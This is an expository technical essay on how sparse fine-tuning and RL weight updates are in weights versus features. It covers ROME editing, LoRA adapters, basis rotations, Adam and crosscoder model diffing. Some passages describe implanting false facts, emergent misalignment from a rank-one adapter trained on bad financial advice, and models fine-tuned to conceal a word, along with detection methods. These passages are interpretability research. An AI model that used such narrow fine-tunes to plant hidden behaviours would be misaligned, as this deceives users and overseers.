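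A dense update can also be dense in features. An update made of random numbers changes nearly every weight and nearly every virtual weight, as updates with no particular structure normally do.

Feature-level sparsity ignores changes below a threshold, but this inequality counts every non-zero coefficient. Riegler and Bölcskei also prove a version that ignores small leftovers, which loosens the lower limit without removing it. If we keep only a chosen set of coefficients in each basis, and the part of the update we drop in each has at most 10% of the update's length, the limit for the four-feature matrix falls from 16 to 0.8² × 16, or 10.24.

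### When features overlap

In superposition, the inner products between different features are no longer zero, so the update ε · g · fᵀ changes other connections too. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 1/64, or 0.016, when d is 4,096. Suppose there are 40,000 random feature directions on each side of the matrix. The changes then fall into three groups:

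| Connection | Number of connections | Typical size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| From f to g | 1 | ε |
| From f to another output feature, or from another input feature to g | 79,998 | 0.016ε |
| From another input feature to another output feature | about 1.6 billion | 0.00024ε |

The last figure is 1/d, the product of two typical overlaps. Arranging the features better would hardly reduce the overlaps. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap between unit directions when they outnumber the dimensions. For 40,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the bound implies a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.0148, only slightly below the 0.0156 of random directions.

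Whether this update changes "only one" connection depends on the threshold for counting a change. The largest of the 79,998 overlaps in the middle row would be around 0.07, so only one connection would count as changed at a threshold of 0.1ε, but about 42,000 would at 0.01ε. Saying that an update alters only one feature therefore means that only one change is clearly larger than the interference.

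The small changes can add up on real inputs, because many features are active at once. Suppose f is absent from the input and k other features are active, each with a value of about 1. Their overlaps with f have random signs, and fᵀx is typically about √(k/d) instead of zero. With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the update writes g at about 16% of its intended strength even though f is absent.

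The worst case is much larger. Shi and colleagues bound this cross-talk at k times the largest overlap, for feature values between −1 and 1. Even if no overlap exceeded 1/64, 100 active features could contribute up to 1.56, more than f itself contributes at full strength. The total would reach 1.56 only if all 100 contributions had the same sign.

Features in a trained network are unlikely to be random directions, though. Shi and colleagues describe toy models in which correlated features form clusters, so related features may overlap far more than unrelated ones. If the directions for French and Italian overlapped by 0.5, an update that read along the French direction would also change the connection from Italian to g by 0.5ε. This interference is most likely to affect the features closest in meaning to the intended one.

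A different read direction can reduce the leak. Suppose f is (1, 0) and a neighbouring feature is (0.6, 0.8). Reading along f picks up 0.6 of the neighbour. Reading along r = (1, −0.75) still picks up all of f, because rᵀf = 1, but none of the neighbour, because 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. However, r also responds to anything else along the vertical axis, which reading along f would ignore. When features outnumber dimensions, no read direction can cancel all the others, so we have to choose which ones to cancel.

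### Removing most of the entries

The RL updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured are sparse and almost full rank, whereas the aligned update ε · g · fᵀ is dense and has rank one. But deleting entries of the aligned update at random is enough to make it look like the RL updates.

Take ε · g · fᵀ, keep a randomly chosen share p of its entries, and set the rest to zero. If M is a matrix with a 1 for each entry we keep and a 0 for each entry we delete, the result is

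ΔW = ε · diag(g) · M · diag(f),

where diag(g) is the matrix with the entries of g on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The virtual weight from f to g is the sum of ε · g_a² · f_b² over the entries we keep. This sum is ε for the full matrix, so keeping a fraction p of the entries reduces it to about pε. The squared entries of the masked matrix add up to about pε². The component of the masked matrix along the original update has a squared length of about (pε)², which is a fraction p of that total. If we keep 20% of the entries, about 20% of the masked update's squared length is therefore on the intended connection.

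If neither g nor f contains a zero, multiplying by diag(g) and diag(f) can't change the rank, so the masked update has the same rank as M. A large random matrix of ones and zeros almost always has full rank, unless nearly all of its entries are the same.

The earlier sign-matched update, which changed 20% of the weights in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, is a masked update of this kind. It changed the intended virtual weight about 2,000 times as much as a typical other one, because the 80% of its squared length outside the intended connection is spread over 16.8 million others. The update would have the maximum possible rank, 4,096, yet it stretches vectors at least about 16 times as far in its strongest direction as in any perpendicular one.

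The leftovers stay small only if the mask has no pattern that matches the features. Suppose we keep only the diagonal of the 4 × 4 update that connects u₂ to u₃. The remaining entries are 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.1. They change the connection from u₂ to u₃ by 0.1, but they also change the connections from u₁ to u₄, from u₃ to u₂ and from u₄ to u₁ by 0.1 each. The intended connection again accounts for a quarter of the squared length, and so does each of the other three.

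This calculation is not evidence that real RL updates have this structure. The earlier random-sign update has the same coordinate sparsity and rank, but it doesn't target any particular connection. Real updates also don't have random masks, because rounding to bfloat16 is more likely to erase a small change to a large weight than the same change to a small one. Mukherjee and colleagues contrast sparse updates with low-rank ones and conclude that the RL updates do not stay within a subspace. They are right about rank, but a very weak direction adds as much to the rank as a strong one.

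### Editing a single fact

Researchers have also built rank-one updates deliberately. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method for replacing one fact in a language model with another. It was tested on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion). Both models are small and old by current standards, but ROME is still a clear example of a dense update with a narrow target.

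"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" first looked for where the model recalls a fact. The experiment gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. It then restored one internal activation vector at a time. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the contributions of the MLPs (the blocks of neurons in each layer) recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens.

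ROME edits the matrix W that carries the output of one MLP's neurons back to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat this matrix as a memory that returns a value, v = Wk, when it receives a key k. The key for a subject is the vector of neuron activations at the subject's last token, averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the name. To find the new value v\*, they search for an output vector that makes the model predict the new answer, with a penalty for changing how it completes "[subject] is a". The edited matrix is

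Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

Λ is the write direction. It points from the matrix's current output for k\* to the desired one. The read direction is C⁻¹k\*, where C = KKᵀ is the uncentred covariance of the keys, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text. It records how strongly ordinary keys extend in each direction. For any key k, the edit adds the difference v\* − Wk\* multiplied by

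(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

This fraction equals 1 when k = k\*, and for any other key it measures the strength of the leak. Of all changes that make the matrix return v\* for k\*, this one has the smallest total squared effect on the outputs for the sampled keys.

C shifts an edit's interference from common inputs to rare ones. Suppose keys have two coordinates and ordinary text uses the first far more, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let k\* be (1, 1). If we read along k\*, the common key (1, 0) and the rare key (0, 1) each receive 50% of the edit. If we read along C⁻¹k\* = (0.01, 1) instead, the common key receives about 1% and the rare key about 99%.

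Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time, and compared ROME with other methods. The first two columns below give the percentage of cases in which the new, false answer became more probable than the true one, for the edited statement and for paraphrases of it. The third column uses prompts about similar subjects for which the original answer is true, and gives the percentage on which that answer was still the more probable of the two.

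| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with a cap on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |

To install a false statement in GPT-2 XL, ROME edits a matrix of about 10 million weights and changes nearly all of them. Even so, the score on neighbouring facts fell by only 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL and by 4.1 points in GPT-J, from 83.0 to 78.9. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer installed the false statement just as well but did far more damage to neighbouring facts.

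The comparison with Knowledge Neurons bears most directly on coordinate sparsity. That method changes only the weights of neurons that seem to be associated with a fact. It changes fewer weights than ROME, but it rarely installed the new fact, and it disturbed the neighbours slightly more. The two methods also differ in how they choose what to write, so this isn't a controlled test of sparse against dense edits, but it shows that restricting an edit to a few neurons doesn't necessarily make it more precise.

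ROME has side effects, roughly where one would expect them from the overlap argument. In a separate test, accuracy on unrelated facts was 24.2% both before and after editing. Meng and colleagues consider this test insensitive because an edit is most likely to affect related subjects. Fifteen volunteers also compared text from the edited models with text from models given the capped fine-tuning. They found ROME's text more consistent with the inserted fact but somewhat less fluent.

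A successful edit can change a lot of text about its subject. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still wrongly placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy and astrophysics, as it had before the edit. The edits also work in only one direction. After an edit teaches the model that the Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle, the model needs a second edit to learn that the iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle.

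The edit also leaves a recognizable pattern in the weights. ROME adds a rank-one matrix to W, so every row of W changes by a multiple of the same vector. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to use this pattern to identify the edited layer. A list of changed weights would be much less informative, since it would include nearly the whole matrix.

ROME is good evidence that a dense update can have a narrow effect, but weaker evidence that such an update changes only one connection between features. The edit changes one association between a key and a value, but that association may involve many features. The key k\* is a vector of neuron activations that may combine many features of the subject, such as being a person, being French and being a scientist. The search for v\* can also combine many output features.

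### Rank-one adapters

A rank-one update can be written with one read direction and one write direction, but neither has to be a feature, so the update can change many connections between features. Changing a single weight, for example, is a rank-one update whose read and write directions each lie on an axis, and it altered all 16 connections in the four-feature matrix. If the features are perpendicular, the read direction is an equal mixture of 100 input features, and the write direction is an equal mixture of 100 output features, the update changes 10,000 connections by ε/100 each.

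This question arises in practice with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and adds a trained low-rank matrix, called an adapter, to them. A rank-one adapter adds a multiple of b · aᵀ, where a and b are vectors learned during training. LoRA does not require either vector to align with an individual feature.

Such an adapter can cause emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers showed this with a rank-one adapter in 2025 and supplied five datasets that can cause it.

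*An Emergent Mirage* used the same setup to test whether emergent misalignment is robust. It used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the financial-advice data, which had produced the strongest effects in the earlier work. One version trained a single rank-one adapter with a scaling factor of 256. The other trained rank-32 adapters throughout the model, to test whether a less restricted update would behave differently. Since the robustness of emergent misalignment is in question, the 2025 result is best taken as showing that one adapter can change behaviour broadly, not that it reliably will.

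A single rank-one adapter can only add a multiple of b to its matrix's output, so any change in the model's behaviour, however broad, has to start with a change along b. A broad change could arise in at least two ways. The vector b might lie close to one general feature, such as a tendency to give harmful advice, which later layers use in many contexts. The update would then be sparse in features even though it affected behaviour widely. Alternatively, b might be a mixture of many features that each affect a different kind of answer, in which case the update would have rank one without being sparse in features. To distinguish these cases, we would need to know which features b contains, and we can't determine that from the rank of the update or the breadth of the behaviour.

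## Do individual weight coordinates have any special meaning?

Coordinate sparsity is counted in the basis used to store the weights, but we can rewrite much of a transformer in another basis. This change, called a function-preserving rotation, alters nearly every stored number but leaves the model's output the same for every input.

### Rotating the residual stream

Each transformer block reads a vector x from the residual stream and adds its output back to the stream. In most current models, x first passes through RMSNorm, which in its simplest form divides x by its length, up to a constant factor. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that we can rotate the residual stream of such a network without changing what the network computes, a property they call computational invariance.

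Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, so that QᵀQ is the identity. The argument follows a vector through the network:

1. We multiply the embedding matrix, which turns each token into a vector, by Q. The residual stream now starts as Qx instead of x.
2. RMSNorm divides Qx by its length. This is the same as the length of x, so the result is Q times the old result.
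3. We replace the block's input matrix W with WQᵀ. It computes WQᵀQx, which equals Wx, so the inside of the block receives exactly what it received before.
4. We multiply the block's output matrix by Q. The block now adds Qz, and the residual stream becomes Qx + Qz = Q(x + z).
5. After the last block, the matrix that produces the logits undoes the rotation in the same way as in step 3.

Ashkboos and colleagues used this freedom to compress models. They rotated the residual stream so that its least active directions lay along a few axes, then deleted those axes. In *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) use the same invariance but also consider how sensitive the model's output is to each direction.

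The rotation changes the coordinate sparsity of an update. Let Q be the 4 × 4 matrix whose rows are the features u₁ to u₄ from the earlier example. Suppose fine-tuning makes an update ΔW that adds 0.4 to row 2, column 3 of an input matrix. In the rotated model, the update is ΔWQᵀ, whose second row is (0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2) and whose other rows are zero, so four weights change instead of one.

For the activation vector (1, 2, 3, 0), the original update raises the second output by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The rotated model holds the same activation as (3, 1, 0, −2), and its update raises the second output by 0.6 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.2. (RMSNorm would divide both vectors by the same length, √14.)

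For some matrices we can also rotate the output side, and then fine-tuning changes all 16 stored numbers, as in the earlier example. The same weight change therefore has a coordinate sparsity of 93.75%, 75% or 0%, depending on how we write the model. The change has rank one in every version, and the squares of its entries always add up to 0.16.

Suppose an RL update leaves 80% of the weights unchanged. If we applied the same random rotation to the weights before and after the update, almost all of them would differ in exact arithmetic. If we stored the rotated weights in bfloat16, rounding would erase some of the smallest changes, so the count would be different.

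### Learned gains

In practice, however, RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, and unequal gains don't commute with rotations. If the gains are 2 and 1, the vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1). If we first rotate (1, 1) onto the horizontal axis, then apply the gains and rotate back, we get (2, 2).

Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proved that if the gains distinguish all coordinates from one another, the only orthogonal changes of basis left are signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs. In five public models, several coordinates had the same gain in some layers, but no two had matching gains in every layer. Signed permutations don't alter coordinate sparsity, because they move each weight to a new position without mixing it with others.

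The restriction disappears if we fold the gains into the next matrix. Multiplying column j of W by gain j has the same effect as applying the gain first, and leaves a plain RMSNorm that commutes with every rotation. Ashkboos and colleagues treat the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, similarly. If fine-tuning hasn't changed the gains, folding them in doesn't alter which weights changed. If it has changed gain j, all of column j changes. So the separate gains single out a set of axes, but we can fold the gains into the weights without affecting what the model computes.

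Even with the gains in place, a coordinate's number is only a label. Coordinate 17 in one model may correspond to minus coordinate 203 in another that computes the same function. Sweeney reordered the coordinates of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, flipped the signs of some, and changed a LoRA adapter for classifying the sentiment of film reviews to match. Accuracy was 0.945 before the change and 0.944 after. When Sweeney reordered the adapter's coordinates but ignored the sign flips, accuracy fell to 0.523, about chance.

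Subtracting one model file from another is still valid. Sweeney found that models fine-tuned from the same base mostly keep their coordinates in the inherited positions, so W₁ − W₀ compares corresponding weights. However, the number of zeros in the resulting matrix still depends on the basis.

### Features rotate with the model

Researchers commonly look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. In a simple version, an encoder matrix A turns an activation x into feature values v = ReLU(Ax + b). A decoder matrix D, whose columns are the feature directions, then gives the reconstruction x̂ = Dv + c. Training minimizes

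‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ|vᵢ|,

where the first term measures the error and the second penalizes using many features.

Suppose we rotate the model by Q and replace A with AQᵀ, D with QD and c with Qc. The encoder then computes AQᵀQx + b = Ax + b, as before, so every feature has the same value on every piece of text. The reconstruction becomes Qx̂, which is as far from Qx as x̂ was from x. Both terms of the objective are therefore unchanged.

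Virtual weights also stay the same under rotation. An input feature f becomes Qf and the matrix becomes WQᵀ, so the connection to an output feature g is gᵀWQᵀQf = gᵀWf. The number of virtual weights that fine-tuning changes by more than a given threshold is therefore the same in every rotated version of the model.

This is a limited advantage of counting features, because a wrong dictionary can be rotated just as well as a right one. A second autoencoder trained from scratch on the rotated activations might also learn different features, because the objective is invariant to rotation but some methods of minimizing it are not. The lack of special axes is also part of the reason for using autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) notes that there is little reason to expect features in the residual stream to line up with its coordinates.

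### Where an index identifies something

Some coordinates in a transformer are not arbitrary. Each neuron in an MLP applies a nonlinear function to its own input, which fixes the axes. We can reorder the neurons without changing what the MLP computes, but we can't mix them. For example, if two ReLU neurons receive 1 and −1, they output (1, 0). If we rotate their inputs by 45 degrees to (√2, 0), apply the ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1) instead.

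One of a weight's two indices in an MLP matrix has special meaning because it identifies a neuron. In the input matrix, this is the row index, while the column index identifies a coordinate of the residual stream. Rotating the residual stream mixes the columns but not the rows, so an update confined to the incoming weights of 50 neurons stays confined to those neurons.

Each attention head has a value matrix that turns each token's activation into a shorter vector. The head takes a weighted sum of these vectors, and its output matrix writes the result to the residual stream. We can rotate the value vectors and undo the rotation in the output matrix, because a weighted sum of rotated vectors is the rotated weighted sum. This is why we can rotate a value matrix on both sides. We can't mix the coordinates of different heads, because each head uses different weights in its sum.

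| Part of the transformer | Changes of basis that keep the outputs the same | What an index identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, gains folded in | Any rotation | Nothing on its own |
| Residual stream, gains separate | Reordering and sign flips | A coordinate with its own gains |
| Value vectors inside one head | Any rotation | Nothing on its own |
| Set of heads | Reordering | A head |
| MLP neurons | Reordering | A neuron |
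| Vocabulary | None | A token |

The last row covers the embedding matrix, where each token has its own vector. Everett and Paquette (2026) point out in *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions* that a token's vector receives a non-zero gradient only when that token appears in the batch.

### Adam depends on the stored axes

The training method can also make coordinates matter, though plain gradient descent does not. It subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights. If we rotate the weights, the gradient and the step rotate with them, so training in either basis leads to the same model.

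Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, behaves differently because its steps depend on the choice of axes. It keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, the result is approximately the sign of each gradient. With a gradient of (3, 4) and a learning rate of η, Adam moves both weights by η, so the step is 45 degrees from each axis. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves only the first weight. In the original axes, that step is about 53 degrees from the first axis instead of 45.

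*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) tested this on pairs of small transformers that computed the same function at the start of training. Attention depends on a head's query and key matrices only through their product, so Singh rotated both matrices in one copy without changing the product. Singh then trained both copies on the same data in the same order.

Under plain gradient descent, the two copies differed by no more than rounding error would explain. Under Adam, they separated at the first step, about 10,000 times as far as two copies that differed only by a perturbation of 10⁻⁷. By the end of training, their query–key products differed by 56%.

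Singh found the same pattern in LoRA adapters. Rotating the space between an adapter's two matrices doesn't change their product, but it changed Adam's updates, starting with the first step. The final losses on unseen text differed by only 0.0008 nats, so in that test the choice of basis affected which weights Adam reached but had little effect on how well they worked.

Mixing the weights more thoroughly does harm training. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 trained with Adam did significantly worse after a rotation that mixed weights from across the network than it did with ordinary Adam. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, also found that random rotations of the parameter space made Adam worse at training transformers.

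The coordinates in which weights are stored aren't the best ones for training, though. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) shows that several newer optimizers amount to an Adam-like step in a rotated coordinate system. Its own optimizer, which chooses the rotation during training, pretrained models about 1.3 times as efficiently as AdamW, the standard variant of Adam.

### Axes that trained models favour

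Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times as large as any other. In theory the coordinates are interchangeable, so large activations should be spread across all of them. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, later looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 such outliers.

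They measured the effect with kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a few values are far larger than the rest. It is 3 for a normal distribution, and should be about 3 if features point in random directions. The model's activations had a far higher kurtosis, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

Replacing LayerNorm with an operation that treats all directions alike didn't remove the outliers. Low numerical precision was also an unlikely cause, because the loss barely changed when Elhage and colleagues rotated the trained model's weights. They then trained new models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models learned as well as the original, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. When every layer shared the same rotation, the outliers reappeared along the axes in which the layers computed.

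Elhage and colleagues provisionally concluded, by elimination, that Adam causes the outliers, and later experiments support this. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced a version of Adam that computes its running averages in a rotated basis, which almost eliminated the outliers. *S2D* (2026) cites work in which models trained with Adam had an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) above 100, while models trained with plain gradient descent had a much lower one.

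The axes that Adam favoured partly explain why deleting one number, the super weight, can wreck a model. The super weight produces an enormous activation in a single coordinate of the residual stream. Rotating the residual stream of Llama-7B, which has 4,096 coordinates, would spread the super weight's contribution over a column of 4,096 numbers, and deleting any one of them would do far less damage.

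A few dozen outliers don't give meaning to the other thousand or more coordinates, however. Nor does a large activation on an axis show that the axis stands for one property of the text. (Models that developers train to have mostly zero weights are a separate case, since that training favours the stored axes directly.)

### Rotating layers before reinforcement learning

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the positions that RL changes depend on the coordinates in which the pretrained weights are written. They had already found that different RL runs from the same model tend to change the same positions. They compared five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of positions changed in both by the number changed in either. In one layer's attention output matrix, this ratio averaged 0.55, against 0.37 expected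 by chance. The shared changes formed stripes along rows of the query, key and value matrices and columns of the output matrix. These rows and columns are the internal coordinates of the attention heads.

For the intervention, they rewrote two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with four billion parameters, before RL. In layer 25, they applied a random rotation to the value vectors inside each head and undid it in the output matrix. In layer 20, they did the same and also shuffled the heads, moving each head's query, key, value and output weights together. Neither change affects the model's outputs.

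The experiment compared an ordinary RL run with a second ordinary run and with a run that started from the rewritten model. The overlap score was |M′ ∩ M| / |M|, where M and M′ are the sets of weight positions that changed in the two runs being compared. If the positions were unrelated, the score would equal the share of all weights in M′. The overlap fell to that chance level in the two rewritten layers but stayed high in all the untouched layers.

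Zhu and colleagues call this "strong causal evidence" that the geometry of the pretrained model determines where updates go. They argue that each RL step can move the model only a little, and that the structure of the pretrained matrices steers the step in some directions rather than others.

The rewritten model computed the same function as the original, so the experiment shows that the positions of the weight changes depend on how the pretrained weights are written. It is weaker evidence about geometry more broadly, because a rotation turns the directions in which a matrix acts strongly but doesn't change how strong they are or how sensitive the loss is to them. The intervention disrupted the alignment between those directions and the stored axes.

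The overlap score can fall even if RL makes exactly the same change to the model's computation in both runs. Suppose we swap two heads before the second run, and training strengthens the same head as before. The changed weights are now in the other head's old position, so the score drops. A rotation has the same effect. Plain gradient descent, for example, would produce a rotated version of the original update, and the positions of the changed weights would no longer match.

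We also have reasons to expect a real difference in these runs. Zhu and colleagues trained with AdamW, which would take different steps after the rotation. They also found that RL changes small weights more often than expected by chance, and a rotation alters which weights are small. To tell a real difference from a change of notation, we could rotate the second update back into the original basis and compare the two matrices.

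On either explanation, the positions of changed weights are a poor guide to function. Suppose someone listed the weights that RL changed in the value and output matrices of layer 25 and called them the model's subnetwork for mathematics. If the developers had stored the same function in rotated form, the same training recipe would have produced a list that matched the first no better than chance. A list of changed heads would be easier to defend, because the rotation in layer 25 doesn't mix heads, but a head can carry many features, and the list wouldn't show which of them changed.

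## How are the features changed by fine-tuning counted, and how reliable is the count?

To count the features that fine-tuning changed, researchers first have to learn a list of directions meant to represent features from the model's activations, usually with a sparse autoencoder. They call the list a dictionary and each entry a latent. The separate word is useful because a latent may not match any feature the network uses.

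### Training one dictionary for two models

To train an autoencoder, researchers run the model on a large amount of text, record the activation vector at one layer for each token, and adjust the encoder and decoder by gradient descent. The second term of the loss given earlier, λ · Σ|vᵢ|, is an L1 penalty. It sets most latents to zero but also shrinks the ones that stay active. If a latent with a direction of length one should have the value 1, the loss is (1 − v)² + λv, which is smallest at v = 1 − λ/2. A TopK autoencoder avoids this shrinkage by keeping the k largest values, setting the others to zero, and minimizing only the reconstruction error.

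Autoencoders trained separately on each model can't be compared entry by entry, because latent 500 in one doesn't correspond to latent 500 in the other. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses a dictionary trained on the original model, Gemma 3 1B, for the fine-tuned versions too. The dictionary stays fixed, so any change in the latents comes from the model. However, a direction that the model uses only after fine-tuning has no entry of its own, so it ends up in the reconstruction error or spread over existing entries. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoid this by training one dictionary on pooled activations from the base model and all its RL checkpoints.

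A crosscoder goes further and gives each latent a separate direction in each model. Its encoder reads both models' activations on the same token and computes one list of latent values, fⱼ. Its two decoders then multiply each fⱼ by a vector bⱼ to rebuild the base model's activation and by a vector tⱼ to rebuild the fine-tuned model's. The original version minimizes

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_tuned − ĥ_tuned‖² + λ · Σ fⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖tⱼ‖),

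where h is an activation and ĥ its reconstruction. The penalty includes the lengths of the decoder vectors because the crosscoder could otherwise halve every fⱼ, double every vector, and pay half the penalty for the same reconstruction.

If only the fine-tuned model uses a feature, bⱼ has nothing to rebuild and should shrink to zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, therefore sort latents by the score

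½ · (1 + (‖tⱼ‖ − ‖bⱼ‖) / max(‖tⱼ‖, ‖bⱼ‖)).

| Score | Label | What it means for the two vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | Base-only | tⱼ is at most 20% as long as bⱼ |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Shared | The shorter is at least 80% as long as the longer |
| 0.9 to 1 | Fine-tuned-only | bⱼ is at most 20% as long as tⱼ |

Latents between these ranges get no label.

The score ignores direction, so it would count a feature as shared if fine-tuning changed the direction of its vector but not the length. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, found many "shared" latents whose two vectors were nearly perpendicular, and some whose vectors pointed in opposite directions. They compared two models trained separately from scratch, so the problem is probably milder after fine-tuning. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026)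 also measures the angle between the vectors, and divides shared latents into those that fine-tuning preserved, amplified, attenuated or redirected.

### Features that only look new

Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat-tuned version at a middle layer. Using a crosscoder with the L1 penalty, they labelled 3,176 latents as chat-only. Most of these latents were also present in the base model, so the count overstates how many features chat tuning created. The L1 penalty can cause this mislabelling in two ways.

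The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. These strengths give a score of 0.85, which is below the chat-only range. But the penalty reduces both strengths by λ/2, as it did for the single autoencoder. With λ = 0.6, the chat strength falls to 0.7 and the base strength falls to zero. The score is then 1, so a feature that the base model already had is classified as chat-only.

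The second, latent decoupling, can happen even if a feature is equally strong in both models. A crosscoder can represent the feature with one shared latent, at a penalty of f(‖b‖ + ‖t‖), or with a base-only latent and a chat-only latent that are active on the same text, at a penalty of f‖b‖ + f‖t‖. The two penalties are equal, so the loss doesn't favour the shared latent, which is the correct description. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with a cosine similarity of 1 between the two directions.

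To find out how often this happens, they calculated the multiple of each chat-only latent that best fitted the base model's activations and divided it by the multiple that best fitted the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They calculated one ratio on the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, which contains shrunken features, and another on the part it did reconstruct, which contains decoupled features. Most of the 3,176 latents exceeded the limit for at least one ratio, which was 0.2 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

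They fix this by replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps an average of k latents per input across a batch and sets the others to zero. The loss no longer penalizes the length of decoder vectors, so it no longer pushes small but useful ones to zero. Splitting a shared feature into two latents now uses two of the k places. Most of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed both tests.

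Minder and colleagues also tested how much of the chat model's behaviour these latents account for. They added latents to the base model's activation, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. Adding all the latents closed 78% of the gap near the start of a response and 59% over full responses. The results were almost identical for the two crosscoders, so both captured about the same amount of behavioural change even though they gave very different counts of new features.

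Among the 3,176 highest-scoring latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder, the higher-scoring half closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, and the lower-scoring half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the score did not identify the more important half.

Over full responses, the part of the chat activation that even the better crosscoder failed to reconstruct carried at least as much of the behavioural difference as the part it reconstructed. A count of latents misses any change that no latent represents. Minder and colleagues also point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different text.

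### Changes that the dictionary misses

Crosscoders can also undercount. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) note in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that training favours shared latents, because a latent that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the loss more than one that helps with only one model's. In their test on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, every type of crosscoder learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones.

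Their solution is to reserve part of the dictionary for each model, so that latents reserved for one model cannot help to reconstruct the other. This recovered more of the 102 exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives, some of them shared concepts labelled as exclusive. The researcher also has to set the number of exclusive latents before training. A crosscoder that reserves 5% of its latents for exclusive features will have 5% in that category whatever fine-tuning did, so we can use it to look for changes but not to count them.

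Narrow fine-tuning is especially hard to detect because it may change little on ordinary text. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the dictionary for differences and add a term to the loss:

‖(h_tuned − h_base) − Σ fⱼ(tⱼ − bⱼ)‖²,

where the sum covers only the reserved latents. Those latents now have to account for the difference between the two activations, however small it is. Part of the training text consists of answers that the two models wrote themselves, which makes the effects of fine-tuning easier to detect.

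Kassem and colleagues applied this to ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to acquire a particular behaviour, such as believing a false fact, concealing a word or giving the kind of bad advice that leads to emergent misalignment. For each model, they examined the three reserved latents with the highest relative decoder length, because the effects of fine-tuning are "typically concentrated in one or two dominant latents". They report that adding or subtracting these latents' directions induced or suppressed the trained behaviour. This suggests that narrow fine-tuning can be very sparse in features, but they did not count the total number of latents that changed.

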